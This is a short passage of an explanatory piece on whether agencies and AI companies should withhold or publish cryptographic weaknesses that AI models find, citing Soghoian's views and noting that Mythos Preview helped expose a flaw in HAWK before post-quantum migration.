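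The rules would give the agency time to protect military networks and might keep a dangerous method from spreading. They would also let the agency exploit a weakness before the people who rely on the algorithm know about it. The US process for deciding whether to reveal flaws may not prevent this, because Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in any decision to keep a weakness secret.

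Stopping the research also has risks. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it. The review group asked AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts, which would help organisations choose what to switch to. Mythos Preview helped expose a weakness in HAWK before anyone had to rely on HAWK. A long pause could leave a similar weakness in ML-KEM or ML-DSA undiscovered while governments and companies spend years switching to them.
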